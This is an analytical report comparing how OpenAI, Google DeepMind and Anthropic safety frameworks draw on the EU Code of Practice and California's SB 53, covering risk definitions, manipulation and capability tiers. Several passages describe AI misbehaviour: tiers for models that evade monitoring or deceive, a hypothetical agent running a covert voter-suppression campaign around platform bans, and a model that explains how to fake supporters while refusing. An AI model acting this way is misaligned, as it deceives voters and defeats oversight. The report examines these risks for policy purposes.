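METR's example shows what a framework based on the Code could look like. It is a draft for an imaginary developer, with model language in some places and blanks in others. The August 2025 version draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on METR's own survey of company policies. In November METR added SB 53 as a source, along with a key marking whether a passage derives from the specific list in Measure 1.1 or the AI Act, from Measure 1.1's general requirement to describe processes, from SB 53, or directly from none of these.

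In the key, METR interprets the general demand as covering the Code's second to sixth commitments, which run from identifying risks to securing the model. A signatory must also produce Model Reports, report incidents and keep records, but on METR's interpretation it doesn't have to describe its processes for these in its framework. Responsibility for risk also belongs to a later commitment, but Measure 1.1 lists it separately, so the framework must cover it.

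The outline changed little when the framework was extended to cover California. Both versions cover risk assessment, safeguards, testing standards, monitoring, Model Reports, responsibility and the rules for updating, in that order. The November contents list adds subsections on risk reports for internal use and on a changelog, probably because of SB 53.

METR put the example framework in the public domain, so any company may copy it. But METR warned in November that it didn't believe the example was state-of-the-art or reduced risks to acceptable levels, and that it wouldn't recommend the example if no regulation required one. A company could therefore copy all of the example's headings and most of its vocabulary and still have a framework that, in METR's opinion, doesn't make its models safe enough.

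### Comparing the companies' sections

OpenAI's compliance framework follows the Code's order closely, while Google's follows it loosely and with gaps.

| The Code | OpenAI's heading, May 2026 | Google's heading, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk identification (2) | Systemic risk identification | Risk identification |
| Systemic risk analysis (3) | Systemic risk analysis | Inherent risk assessment; residual risk assessment |
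| Systemic risk acceptance determination (4) | Systemic risk acceptance determination; risk tiers | Risk acceptance determination |
| Safety mitigations (5) | Safety mitigations | Risk mitigation; deployment mitigations |
| Security mitigations (6) | Security risk management | Security mitigations |
| Model Reports (7) | Model reporting | No section |
| Responsibility allocation (8) | Allocation of responsibility for risk management | Governance structure |
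| Serious incident reporting (9) | Critical safety incident identification and response | No section |
| Updating the framework (1) | Framework change management | Updates |

Four of OpenAI's headings repeat the Code's word for word. OpenAI also follows the Code's order, except that it puts incidents before security, and it uses California's term for incidents. The text under the headings borrows from the Code too. OpenAI defines the risk of cyberattacks in almost the same words as METR's Code-based example, and it promises to document why the "systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable", a phrase taken from the Code.

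The commitments are harder to match. OpenAI describes tiers for most of its risks, but it doesn't say which safeguards each tier would require or estimate when it expects to reach the next one. Signatories commit to doing both under Measure 1.1. OpenAI names trigger points for lighter tests, such as the release of an updated model, but writes only that it "may from time to time" run them, whereas signatories commit under Measure 1.2 to running them routinely.

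None of this proves that OpenAI is breaking the Code, because only a summary of its EU framework is public. Companies have commercial reasons to keep their forecasts of future capabilities private, so OpenAI may well have given the regulator estimates that it left out of the summary. Published frameworks in general are good evidence of what companies have accepted, but only weak evidence of what they haven't.

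Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has five steps: identify the risks, assess what a model could do without safeguards, apply safeguards, assess the remaining risk, and decide whether to accept it. The Code puts the decision before the safeguards, but if the company does not accept the risk, it has to repeat the process, so the two processes differ less than their order suggests. Google's terms for the risk before and after safeguards, "inherent" and "residual", come from ordinary risk management rather than the Code.

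Elsewhere, the Code's language is easy to recognize, although Google never mentions the Code. For a new version of a model, Google asks whether any change could undermine the justification for why "the risks stemming from the model are acceptable", which is the Code's phrase without the word "systemic". Google also says it has allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization", which is also the Code's wording. Both Google and OpenAI mention "hardening interface-access" to unreleased model parameters, meaning restrictions on how staff and software can access them. The two companies are unlikely to have coined this phrase separately, and the Code is the most likely common source.

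Google's yearly review is close to the Code in substance and wording. Google will assess whether the framework is still appropriate for managing severe risks and, separately, whether the company has adhered to it. It will do this more than once a year if it has reasonable grounds to believe that either has been "materially undermined". Internal governance bodies then review the result. These steps cover nearly everything a developer does in METR's example.

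Google's framework, by contrast, has a governance section with little detail. In one paragraph, Google states that it has clearly defined responsibilities, that legal, compliance and safety reviews take place, and that it has procedures for escalating problems. Unlike OpenAI, Google doesn't name a responsible body.

Like OpenAI, Google gives no dates for reaching its next thresholds. It recommends a security level for each of its critical thresholds, which brings it closer to Measure 1.1 than OpenAI, but leaves its choice of other safeguards open until a model reaches a threshold. Google's framework has no section on Model Reports, which would be acceptable under METR's interpretation. The closest provision says that Google aims to share information with governments if a model reaches a critical threshold and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. The Code requires a report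 on every model with systemic risk before release, so if Google is meeting that duty, it must be doing so through another document.

Anthropic's compliance framework, as Anthropic describes it, has broadly the same parts as OpenAI's. Anthropic has also stated the framework's purpose more clearly since the December 2025 announcement. When it introduced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy two months later, it listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code as rules that require developers to publish frameworks, and wrote that it addresses those requirements through public documents "including" the compliance framework. Meeting the EU Code's requirements is therefore one of the framework's purposes, though other documents may also address them.

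By contrast, Anthropic's voluntary policy, its best-known safety document, had become less like the Code seven months after the Code came out. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced a structure of capability levels and matching safeguards, which was much closer to the Code's tiers, with sections on industry-wide recommendations, the safety roadmap and Risk Reports. Anthropic would therefore appear to be moving away from the Code in a comparison based only on this policy, and toward it in one based only on the compliance framework.

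### When a company must update a Model Report

OpenAI's rules for updating Model Reports can be compared unusually closely with the Code, because OpenAI sets them out in detail and cites an appendix of the Code by number. OpenAI notes that its Model Reports also serve as the "transparency reports" required in California.

OpenAI will update a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. This could happen, for example, if further training has materially changed what the model can do, if new uses or connections to OpenAI's other systems have materially raised the risk, or if a serious incident has occurred. OpenAI will reassess the systemic risks before each update.

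There is also a regular check. Every six months OpenAI will decide whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary in any of three cases:

1. The model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last update.
2. OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
3. The model counts as "similarly safe or safer", the Code's category for a model that is no riskier than a suitable one already assessed.

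METR's example has the same interval and the same three exceptions in the same order, but two details differ. METR's imaginary developer carries out a full risk assessment every six months unless an exception applies, whereas OpenAI promises to decide whether an update is needed. And METR's first exception applies only if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances are all unchanged. Propensities are tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive, and affordances are the opportunities a model's surroundings give it, such as the tools it can use or the number of people it can reach.

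If OpenAI kept a model's capabilities constant but connected it to many more tools, the exception would no longer apply under METR's version. It would still apply under OpenAI's, where an update would depend on OpenAI concluding that the new connections had materially increased the risk. OpenAI would probably reach that conclusion in a serious case, but its version leaves more to the company's own judgement, even though the passage's structure and vocabulary are almost entirely the Code's.

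### Did the rules spread from Brussels?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread abroad, often because global companies find it easier to follow one strict standard everywhere. CSIS doubts that this explains why today's rules on advanced AI are similar. It compared nine texts: six American state bills, the Code's safety chapter, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic for legislators. Under all nine, developers are to have a safety framework, publish it in some form, and assess and reduce risks. CSIS concedes that the EU may have had some influence, but argues that the texts evolved together between 2023 and 2025.

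CSIS first cites chronology. It considers President Biden's 2023 executive order the first internationally influential document on governing frontier AI. The order's threshold for training computation is still the reference point for most of the state bills, and EU negotiators used it as a benchmark while writing their own rules. California and New York both kept the order's threshold rather than the EU's. New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, a month before the final Code was published.

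CSIS's second piece of evidence is that some of the same people worked on AI policy in both California and the EU. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, publicly backed SB 1047, the stricter Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and soon afterwards began chairing one of the Code's working groups. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair for the Code's transparency chapter and a co-author of the report on frontier AI that Newsom commissioned after the veto. State lawmakers coordinated with one another, many of the same civil society groups took part in both the US and the EU, and the same few developers lobbied everywhere. Because of this overlap, a similarity between SB 53 and the Code is weak evidence of which influenced the other.

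Companies also copied each other. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first Responsible Scaling Policy, long before the Code. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but OpenAI partly supports the claim. Even in the document that borrows most from the Code, OpenAI credits METR's original proposal for responsible scaling policies, along with international and American risk-management standards.

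The case that the Code influenced companies' frameworks rests mainly on what happened after it was published. At the time, CSET thought it might shape expectations of frontier developers around the world. CSIS's comparison isn't a good test of that prediction because it covers laws and proposals, and the only company text it includes is one Anthropic wrote for legislators. It leaves out the frameworks that companies apply to themselves, where the Code's phrases appear.

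CSIS is probably right about why the frameworks have similar parts, but it is less convincing on their wording. OpenAI's compliance framework is also its legally binding framework in California, yet SB 53 did not require OpenAI to arrange that document under the Code's headings. OpenAI wrote it that way for Europe and then used it in both places, much as Bradford's theory would predict. California's law also influenced OpenAI's European summary, which now has a section named after California's "critical safety incidents".

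## Systemic risk and catastrophic risk

In its compliance framework, OpenAI uses "systemic" for both the risks that the EU regulates and those that California regulates. The two laws define these risks differently. For example, if someone used an AI model to swing an election without hurting anybody, the EU's rules would cover the risk but the American state laws would not.

### The EU definition

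In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues quote the AI Act's definition of systemic risk and draw three essential characteristics from it:

1. The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market. This can be because of the models' reach, or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
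3. The impact can spread at scale across the value chain, from the model to the products and businesses that depend on it.

The definition of systemic risk sets no minimum number of victims or amount of damage. The Code also lists six features that suggest a risk is systemic but are not required. The risk may grow with a model's capabilities, grow with its reach, develop faster than it can be mitigated, trigger other risks, be hard to reverse, or allow a few people to do disproportionate harm.

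The first characteristic could exclude many risks. If older or weaker models can already cause a certain harm, a company might argue that the risk isn't specific to the most advanced models. The Code limits this argument by naming some risks that a signatory must always assess.

### The two routes to identifying a systemic risk

The first route is open-ended. A signatory lists the risks its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It draws on general research, on what it knows about this model and similar ones, including past incidents and near misses, and on information from the AI Office and other official bodies. It then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic.

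The Code gives examples that the signatory has to consider when it draws up the list. They include major accidents, damage to public mental health, discrimination, loss of privacy, harm to the environment and animals, concentration of power, and child sexual abuse material. The Code also names 14 capabilities that could be sources of risk, such as long-term planning and the ability to tell when someone is testing the model. It adds 10 tendencies, such as seeking power or colluding with other AI systems, and 13 circumstances, such as the number of users.

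On the second route, the signatory has no choice. It must treat four risks as systemic for every model the chapter covers:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN):** the model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making such weapons much easier to obtain or much more harmful.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
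- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

Companies had already recognized some of the Code's systemic risks before it was published. Three weeks earlier, the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) described an emerging consensus that frameworks should cover several risks, including CBRN and advanced cyber threats. Their inclusion in a company's 2026 framework is therefore weak evidence that the Code influenced it.

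METR's example framework shows how a developer could follow both routes. The imaginary developer reviews all five areas, always selects the four named risks, and adds others if they stem from advanced capabilities and could do significant harm at scale. In the August 2025 version, it also promises to explain in its model cards why it included or excluded each risk it considered.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have published much less about the open-ended route. OpenAI and Google each describe a process for finding risks, but each arrives at four categories that closely match the Code's, and Anthropic's compliance framework covers the same risks. Perhaps each company searched widely and found nothing else that qualified, or listed further risks only in what it sent to the AI Office. Judging by what they have published, the companies have converged on the Code's fixed list, and it's unclear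 what the open-ended search has added.

Companies cover many of the Code's other examples in policies outside their safety frameworks. Anthropic says it also studies discrimination and child safety, but lists them separately from the risks in its two frameworks. Google leaves other risks to its general responsibility practices. A company can take these problems seriously without ever asking whether one of them is a systemic risk, which would lead to a formal analysis and decision.

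### The American definition

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk much more narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same term and figures.

California's definition also requires that the harm involve a model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon; committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. These correspond roughly to three of the Code's four named risks. The fourth, manipulation, is not on California's list.

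California's requirement that the harm come from a single incident matters as much as the figures. If a popular chatbot slightly worsened the mental health of millions of people over several years, the total harm could be enormous, but no single incident would reach California's threshold. The Code, by contrast, includes public mental health among its examples.

Most catastrophic risks would also count as systemic. A model that could help someone kill thousands of people in California could usually do the same in Europe, so its developer couldn't easily claim that the risk was irrelevant to the EU market. A company that wants one definition for both places could therefore start from the European one and still cover nearly all of the American one, which leaves out manipulation, slow harms and most violations of fundamental rights.

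Anthropic has supported the narrower approach for American law. In a June 2026 policy proposal, it suggested that developers test their models for "a defined set of catastrophic risks" in four categories, including biological weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control (Anthropic, 2026). A fixed list is easier for companies to follow and for regulators to check, but it would not cover a new kind of danger until the law changed.

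### What OpenAI means by "systemic"

In its compliance framework, OpenAI writes that "systemic" refers both to catastrophic risks under California's law and to systemic risks under the AI Act. Taken literally, this is the broadest definition available, because it covers any risk that meets either law's definition.

A page later, OpenAI gives its own definition of systemic risk, which is much closer to California's. It includes "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm" that arise when anyone builds, stores, releases or uses OpenAI's most advanced models. The only figures it gives are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. OpenAI doesn't mention fundamental rights, society as a whole or the EU market in this definition.

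OpenAI's definition introduces the figures with the word "including", which makes them examples of severe harm rather than a minimum. It gives no other measure of severity, so a reader can't tell whether widespread discrimination by a model, for example, would count.

OpenAI's figures don't quite match California's either, because SB 53 counts deaths and serious injuries, while OpenAI's definition mentions only deaths. A chemical attack that killed ten people and badly injured 500 would exceed California's threshold but not OpenAI's. This is probably careless drafting rather than a loophole, because OpenAI has said that "systemic" covers everything California calls catastrophic.

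The European meaning of systemic risk remains only in OpenAI's four risk categories. Its definitions of CBRN and cyber risk follow the Code's almost word for word. Its definition of loss of control combines the Code and California's law in one sentence, which starts with the inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", from the Code, and ends with California's list of murder, assault, extortion and theft.

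For harmful manipulation, OpenAI keeps the Code's phrase about the "strategic distortion of human behavior" but omits its references to beliefs and high-stakes decision-makers. OpenAI's examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. A chatbot that gradually misled one finance minister would easily fit the Code's definition, but less clearly OpenAI's. In practice, "systemic" in OpenAI's framework refers to the Code's four named risks, with a severity threshold like California's.

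### Google's "significant" and "severe" risks

Google DeepMind never uses the word "systemic" in version 3.1 of its framework. It writes about "severe" risks and, since April 2026, about "significant" risks, which are less serious. It gives no number of deaths or amount of damage for either, and the framework's glossary doesn't define the terms.

Google does use several of the AI Act's other terms. Its framework covers severe risks from the "high-impact capabilities" of frontier models, and Google promises "post-market monitoring", the EU's term for monitoring a product after its release. The glossary describes frontier models as trained on a large data set, showing "significant generality" and able to perform a wide range of distinctive tasks, which is very close to the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model.

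Google changes the meaning of at least one of these terms. Under the Act, a model has high-impact capabilities if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models from any developer. Google compares a model's general capabilities with those of "other Google models". If Google fell behind its competitors, its best model would still count as a frontier model under Google's definition, even if it no longer had high-impact capabilities under the Act. If Google were far ahead, it could leave out an older model that still equalled its competitors' best.

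The Act and Google also use "significant" differently. Under the Act, a risk with a significant impact on the EU market is systemic if it meets the other conditions. Google uses "significant" for harm that falls short of severe. Some risks in Google's lower class could therefore already be systemic in the EU. Google has set levels for significant harm only for CBRN and for the risks it groups as AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend). For cyberattacks and manipulation, its published thresholds start at severe harm.

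Google doesn't explain its choice of terms. It may want a vocabulary that isn't tied to any particular law, or it may not want to say publicly which of its models carry systemic risk. The framework alone doesn't show whether Google's severe risks are the same as the EU's systemic risks.

### The risks in each framework

The categories are easier to compare than the definitions. In this table, the entries for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework follow the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison, and those for Anthropic's two documents follow the company's own July 2026 summary.

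| The Code's named risks | OpenAI, compliance framework | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Google, version 3.1 | Anthropic, compliance framework | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Yes | Biological and chemical; nuclear and radiological for research only | Yes | Yes | Chemical and biological only |
| Cyber offence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loss of control | Yes | AI self-improvement; long-range autonomy for research only | AI research and misalignment | Sabotage and loss of control | Misaligned AI; automated research |
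| Harmful manipulation | Exploratory | No | Exploratory | Yes | No |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's compliance frameworks include all four of the Code's risks, as does Google's single framework. OpenAI and Anthropic also have voluntary policies, which they present as their own view of the most serious dangers, and neither policy includes all four. This suggests that the two companies added the extra categories because of legal duties, not because they changed their minds about the dangers.

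A framework can include a risk category but say little about it. OpenAI includes nuclear and radiological weapons in its compliance framework but says that it mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats. It has sensible reasons: much of the knowledge needed for a nuclear weapon is classified, fissile material is hard to get, and OpenAI can't fully study the problem outside a classified setting. Still, its examples of dangerous CBRN capabilities are all biological or chemical.

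Anthropic's voluntary policy and compliance framework differ more, because the voluntary policy has left out cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons since version 3.0. The two documents use the same thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) defined each threshold as a capability level under both documents in the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 refers to the company's "systemic risk areas". It describes the compliance framework, which serves both SB 53 and the EU Code, as setting out how Anthropic assesses and reduces systemic risk. Anthropic has thus adopted the European term for its legal document, while its voluntary policy remains a framework for "catastrophic" risks.

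### Harmful manipulation

Harmful manipulation is the best test of the Code's influence among the four risks, because the Code requires signatories to assess it, California doesn't, and at least one leading company had recently decided to drop it.

OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in 2023, but removed it in April 2025, three months before the final Code came out. In May 2026, OpenAI added persuasion back, but only in the compliance framework. It hadn't restored persuasion to the risks it tracks voluntarily, so the Code is the most likely reason for the addition.

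OpenAI's commitment on manipulation is limited, however. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but says it is still in the early stages of developing an approach to manipulation. It has not described levels of dangerous capability for manipulation. OpenAI argues that many of these risks are best handled by monitoring how people use a model after release, rather than by testing the model beforehand.

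This argument has some merit, because whether an influence campaign works depends on the accounts, the platform and the audience as well as the model, and laboratory tests capture these poorly. Monitoring also shows what people actually try to do, but it starts only once the model is available and covers only OpenAI's own services. Signatories to the Code are expected to use model evaluations when analysing every systemic risk they identify, including manipulation. OpenAI's public text falls short of the Code on this point, though the full version at the AI Office may contain more.

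Google added manipulation to its framework in September 2025 and still calls the threshold exploratory in version 3.1. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes situations, reasonably resulting in severe harm. Google recommends only moderate security for such a model because it expects the harm to develop relatively slowly and society to have ways to defend itself.

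OpenAI seems to have borrowed some of its cautious wording on manipulation from Google, which published its version a month earlier. Both companies call their approach exploratory, describe the field as new, and warn that what they have written "may be substantially changed over time". OpenAI applies the warning to "this risk tier", but its manipulation section has no tiers, which suggests that it adapted the sentence from another document. The Code probably led OpenAI to include manipulation, but Google's example may have influenced how little OpenAI promised.

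Anthropic didn't mention manipulation when it announced its compliance framework, but it has since gone further than either. By September 2026 it was testing new models against two levels of manipulative capability set out in the framework. A model reaches the first if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure work for an influence campaign that would normally need several skilled groups. It reaches the second if it can run the whole deceptive operation with less than 10% human oversight and can also build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over time without their noticing.

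### An election campaign with no deaths

Suppose a political operative gives an AI agent a single instruction, to keep one candidate's supporters at home on election day. For six weeks the agent runs several hundred fake social media accounts. It writes different messages for different groups, replaces accounts when the platform bans them, and talks privately with voters who think they have met a like-minded neighbour. Turnout falls and the candidate narrowly loses, but nobody is hurt and no property is damaged.

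If the election takes place in an EU country, the risk of such a campaign fits the AI Act's definition of systemic risk fairly well. It concerns fundamental rights and society as a whole, and anyone with access to the model could repeat it. A company might object that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, since people ran such campaigns long before advanced AI. Signatories of the Code can't rely on that objection, because the Code already treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk and mentions damage to democratic processes. Meta, which refused to sign, could more easily make it. Before releasing the model, signatories have to write scenarios for the risk, analyse it and decide whether it is acceptable.

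Under SB 53, the same campaign creates no catastrophic risk because it causes no deaths, injuries or property loss, and spreading political lies isn't among the conduct the law lists. Even if the result led to riots that killed 60 people, the company could point out that the model had neither committed a listed crime nor escaped anyone's control. The original campaign also falls below the RAISE Act's thresholds.

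OpenAI's compliance framework covers the campaign because it names election interference, but its Preparedness Framework does not. However, the published compliance framework sets no level of manipulative capability at which OpenAI would delay a model's release. The main risk to the operative would be that OpenAI detected the activity through monitoring and shut it down.

Google's framework might cover the campaign. An election is plausibly a high-stakes situation, but Google's threshold concerns changes in belief "over the course of interactions with the model". The private conversations fit that description better than the public posts, which most voters would read without interacting with the model. Google would also have to regard a lost election as severe harm, and it doesn't say whether harm without deaths can be severe. If Google considered the harm merely significant, the campaign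 would fall below its only threshold for manipulation.

Anthropic's voluntary policy doesn't cover the campaign, but Anthropic tests for something very similar under its compliance framework. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, it put a version of the model without safeguards into a simulation of several social media platforms and told it to run a campaign lasting several weeks. In one scenario the model had to reduce turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate, and in another it had to inflame divisions within a country. Anthropic included account bans and posting limits in the simulation to see whether the model could work around them.

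The model scored within the range for Anthropic's second level, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated and the test seemed to have become too easy to distinguish between strong models. Anthropic concluded that the model could handle the operational side of a campaign, but that nobody had shown it would persuade real people.

Anthropic tests election misuse separately, under its ordinary usage policy. With its normal training, the model refused nearly all of 300 harmful election requests sent as single messages. In longer conversations, it responded appropriately about 90% of the time. In one case, it repeatedly refused to invent a list of fake supporters but described how to make one while explaining its refusal.

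These results partly support OpenAI's doubts about testing before release, since even an elaborate simulation couldn't establish whether the model would change anyone's vote. But Anthropic learned before release that the model could do most of the work of running such a campaign. OpenAI's preferred method would have revealed this only after someone had tried to run one.

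## Risk tiers and the decision that a risk is acceptable

Under the Code's fourth commitment, a signatory sets criteria in advance for deciding whether to release a model, and goes ahead only if it finds the model's risks acceptable. OpenAI and Google both describe such a decision in their public frameworks and use tiers of dangerous capability to support it. Neither has published how much risk it would accept. Anthropic's voluntary policy has moved from fixed rules towards written arguments that the company judges case by case.

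### What Commitment 4 requires

Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces Measure 4.1, under which a signatory defines risk tiers for each systemic risk it has identified. The tiers must describe what a model can do, and may also consider how it tends to behave or estimates of the risk. They must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. A company whose model reaches the top tier therefore has to add a higher one.

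If tiers don't suit a particular risk, the company may use other criteria, except for the four risks that the Code names.

A model in a high tier may still be acceptable once it has good safeguards. The signatory must therefore explain how it will use the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and why its method works. For example, a company might decide to release a model in its second cyber tier only if expert testers almost never get past the safeguards. It would have to write this rule down before it knew how its next model would perform. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* contrasts such advance commitments with leaving the decision to a company's discretion around the time of release.

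The company must also leave a safety margin, because the model may improve after the assessment, the tests may have missed some of its abilities, and people may find ways around the safeguards. The Code doesn't say how large the margin should be, and Anthropic's experience suggests that setting a figure would be hard. Its first policy called for a sixfold buffer, measured by the scale of training, between a tested model and a dangerous one. Anthropic later dropped the number from the policy. It admitted in October 2024 that it hadn't designed its tests in one risk area to establish that buffer, because its techniques couldn't make such precise predictions.

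Under Measure 4.2, a signatory must not proceed with developing a model, using it or putting it on the market if the risks are unacceptable or soon will be. It must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary while it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The signatory also lists in its Model Report the conditions under which its justification for proceeding would no longer hold.

Under Measure 3.4 of the Code (European Commission, 2025), signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may use either words such as "moderate" or "critical" or figures such as percentages and amounts in euros. A company can therefore comply without stating what yearly chance of a deadly attack it would tolerate.

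Strong safeguards can take a long time to build, so a forecast of when a company will reach its next risk tier is useful to both the company and the regulator. The AI Office is to treat companies' statements about future developments as subject to change, so the forecast isn't a promise. METR's example framework (2025) has a separate section for these estimates. Anthropic's voluntary policy and OpenAI's and Google's public frameworks contain no such estimates.

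### OpenAI's three tiers

OpenAI describes three tiers for each of the Code's named risks except manipulation:

| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Help equivalent to public resources, or material help with known methods of attack | Substantial help to small organisations, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carrying out novel attacks when given only a broad goal |
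| CBRN | Minimal advantage over a search engine, or minor help to experts | Enabling novices to create known biological or chemical threats | Enabling experts to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the production of a biological threat without human help |
| Loss of control | Multi-step work below expert level; deception only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | Sustained work at about expert level; reliable evasion of many kinds of monitoring | Better than the best experts at most complex projects; monitoring can't rule out that the model is evading control |

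The upper two tiers come largely from the Preparedness Framework. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes that framework's cyber thresholds, and Tier 3 repeats the "Critical" one word for word. Tier 2 follows "High" closely but specifies that the help goes to "small organizations". A model useful only to a large intelligence agency could therefore reach High without clearly reaching Tier 2.

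The consequences of reaching a tier have changed more than the tier descriptions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets separate safeguard rules for the High and Critical levels. Its compliance framework sets no such rules for Tier 2 or Tier 3 and relies on OpenAI's general promise not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. The Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary, is therefore closer to the Code on this point.

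OpenAI decides which tier a model has reached in two stages. It first runs tests that it can repeat easily, and sets in advance the scores that suggest a new tier. A low score can help rule the tier out, but a high one doesn't prove the model has reached it. OpenAI then gathers other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, and makes "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

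Expert judgement is useful because test results can be misleading. A model may have learned the answers to a test without being able to do the work, or a badly designed test may understate its abilities. But OpenAI doesn't publish the scores it fixes in advance, so outsiders can't tell whether its experts tend to correct misleading results or explain away inconvenient ones.

OpenAI builds in some caution by treating the result of a single round of testing as the least a model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. It also reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. This is a sensible safety margin, but OpenAI gives it as an example of past practice and doesn't promise to do it every time. The practice isn't necessarily a response to the Code either, since Anthropic applied stronger protections to a new model in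 May 2025, two months before the Code's final text, without having determined that they were necessary.

OpenAI departs most clearly from Commitment 4 by setting no tiers for manipulation. The Code requires the monitoring after release that OpenAI prefers, but manipulation is one of the risks the Code names, so a signatory can't replace its tiers with other criteria. Unless the full EU text contains tiers that the public summary leaves out, OpenAI has not kept the commitment.

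### Google's levels and its sequence of decisions

Google DeepMind sets its Critical Capability Levels by studying the main ways a model could contribute to severe harm, then defining the smallest set of capabilities the model would need. It applies the same idea to significant harm to set its lower Tracked Capability Levels.

For CBRN, a model reaches the critical level if it helps people with low to medium resources in ways that add expected harm "at severe scale". It reaches the tracked level if the resulting attacks could do only significant harm. Google has only one level for cyber. If a Google model reached it, Google would need to add a higher one, because the Code requires a tier that its models have not yet reached.

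Google first assesses a model's inherent risk, meaning what it could do without safeguards. If the model has reached none of the levels, Google automatically deems its risk acceptable. Otherwise, Google develops safeguards, tests their robustness, and estimates the residual risk. A model at a critical level also needs a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have made severe risks acceptable. An internal governance body must accept the residual risk before external release.

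Google's safety margin is a set of "alert thresholds" slightly below the critical levels, meant to warn that a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google examines it more closely and draws up a response plan. That plan may be to move the threshold, if Google concludes that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable. This makes sense when the threshold was too sensitive, but it also lets Google revise the threshold after seeing the model's results.

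For misuse risks, Google's rule is narrower than the Code's because it requires safeguards only before a model's external release. Until then, Google can develop the model and use it internally as long as it is satisfied with the security of the weights. Google argues that background checks and access restrictions already deal with misuse by its own staff. The Code requires a signatory to find the risks acceptable before proceeding with development or use, as well as before release, so Google would need to defend that argument to the AI Office.

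A model reaches one of Google's critical levels for AI research if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. Google can watch for early signs, but it can only confirm that a model has reached this level after the acceleration has begun.

### Anthropic's tiers and its looser thresholds

Anthropic says its compliance framework has a "tiered system" for evaluating models. Its two levels for manipulation include the percentage of a campaign that a model can run. This is closer to the Code's idea of a measurable tier than anything OpenAI or Google has published on that risk.

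Anthropic has dropped its implied promise to pause but kept thresholds in its voluntary policy. It says it can't yet specify in great detail in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. For future models, it prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make, because it found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid.

Anthropic also changed its threshold for novices. In May 2025, a model reached the threshold if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" CBRN weapons. A model reaches the 2026 threshold only if it can help someone create or obtain chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage "and deploy" them. A model that could help someone make a weapon but not use it would have met the old threshold but might not meet the new one.

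The policy is most exact about automated research. The threshold for this risk is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible main cause. In Anthropic's example, models normally improve ninefold in a year through extra computation and better methods. Doubling the speed would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

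Anthropic revised even this definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it decided that the threshold wouldn't be met if AI tools were merely preventing a slowdown. It says that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage rather than rely on that conclusion alone.

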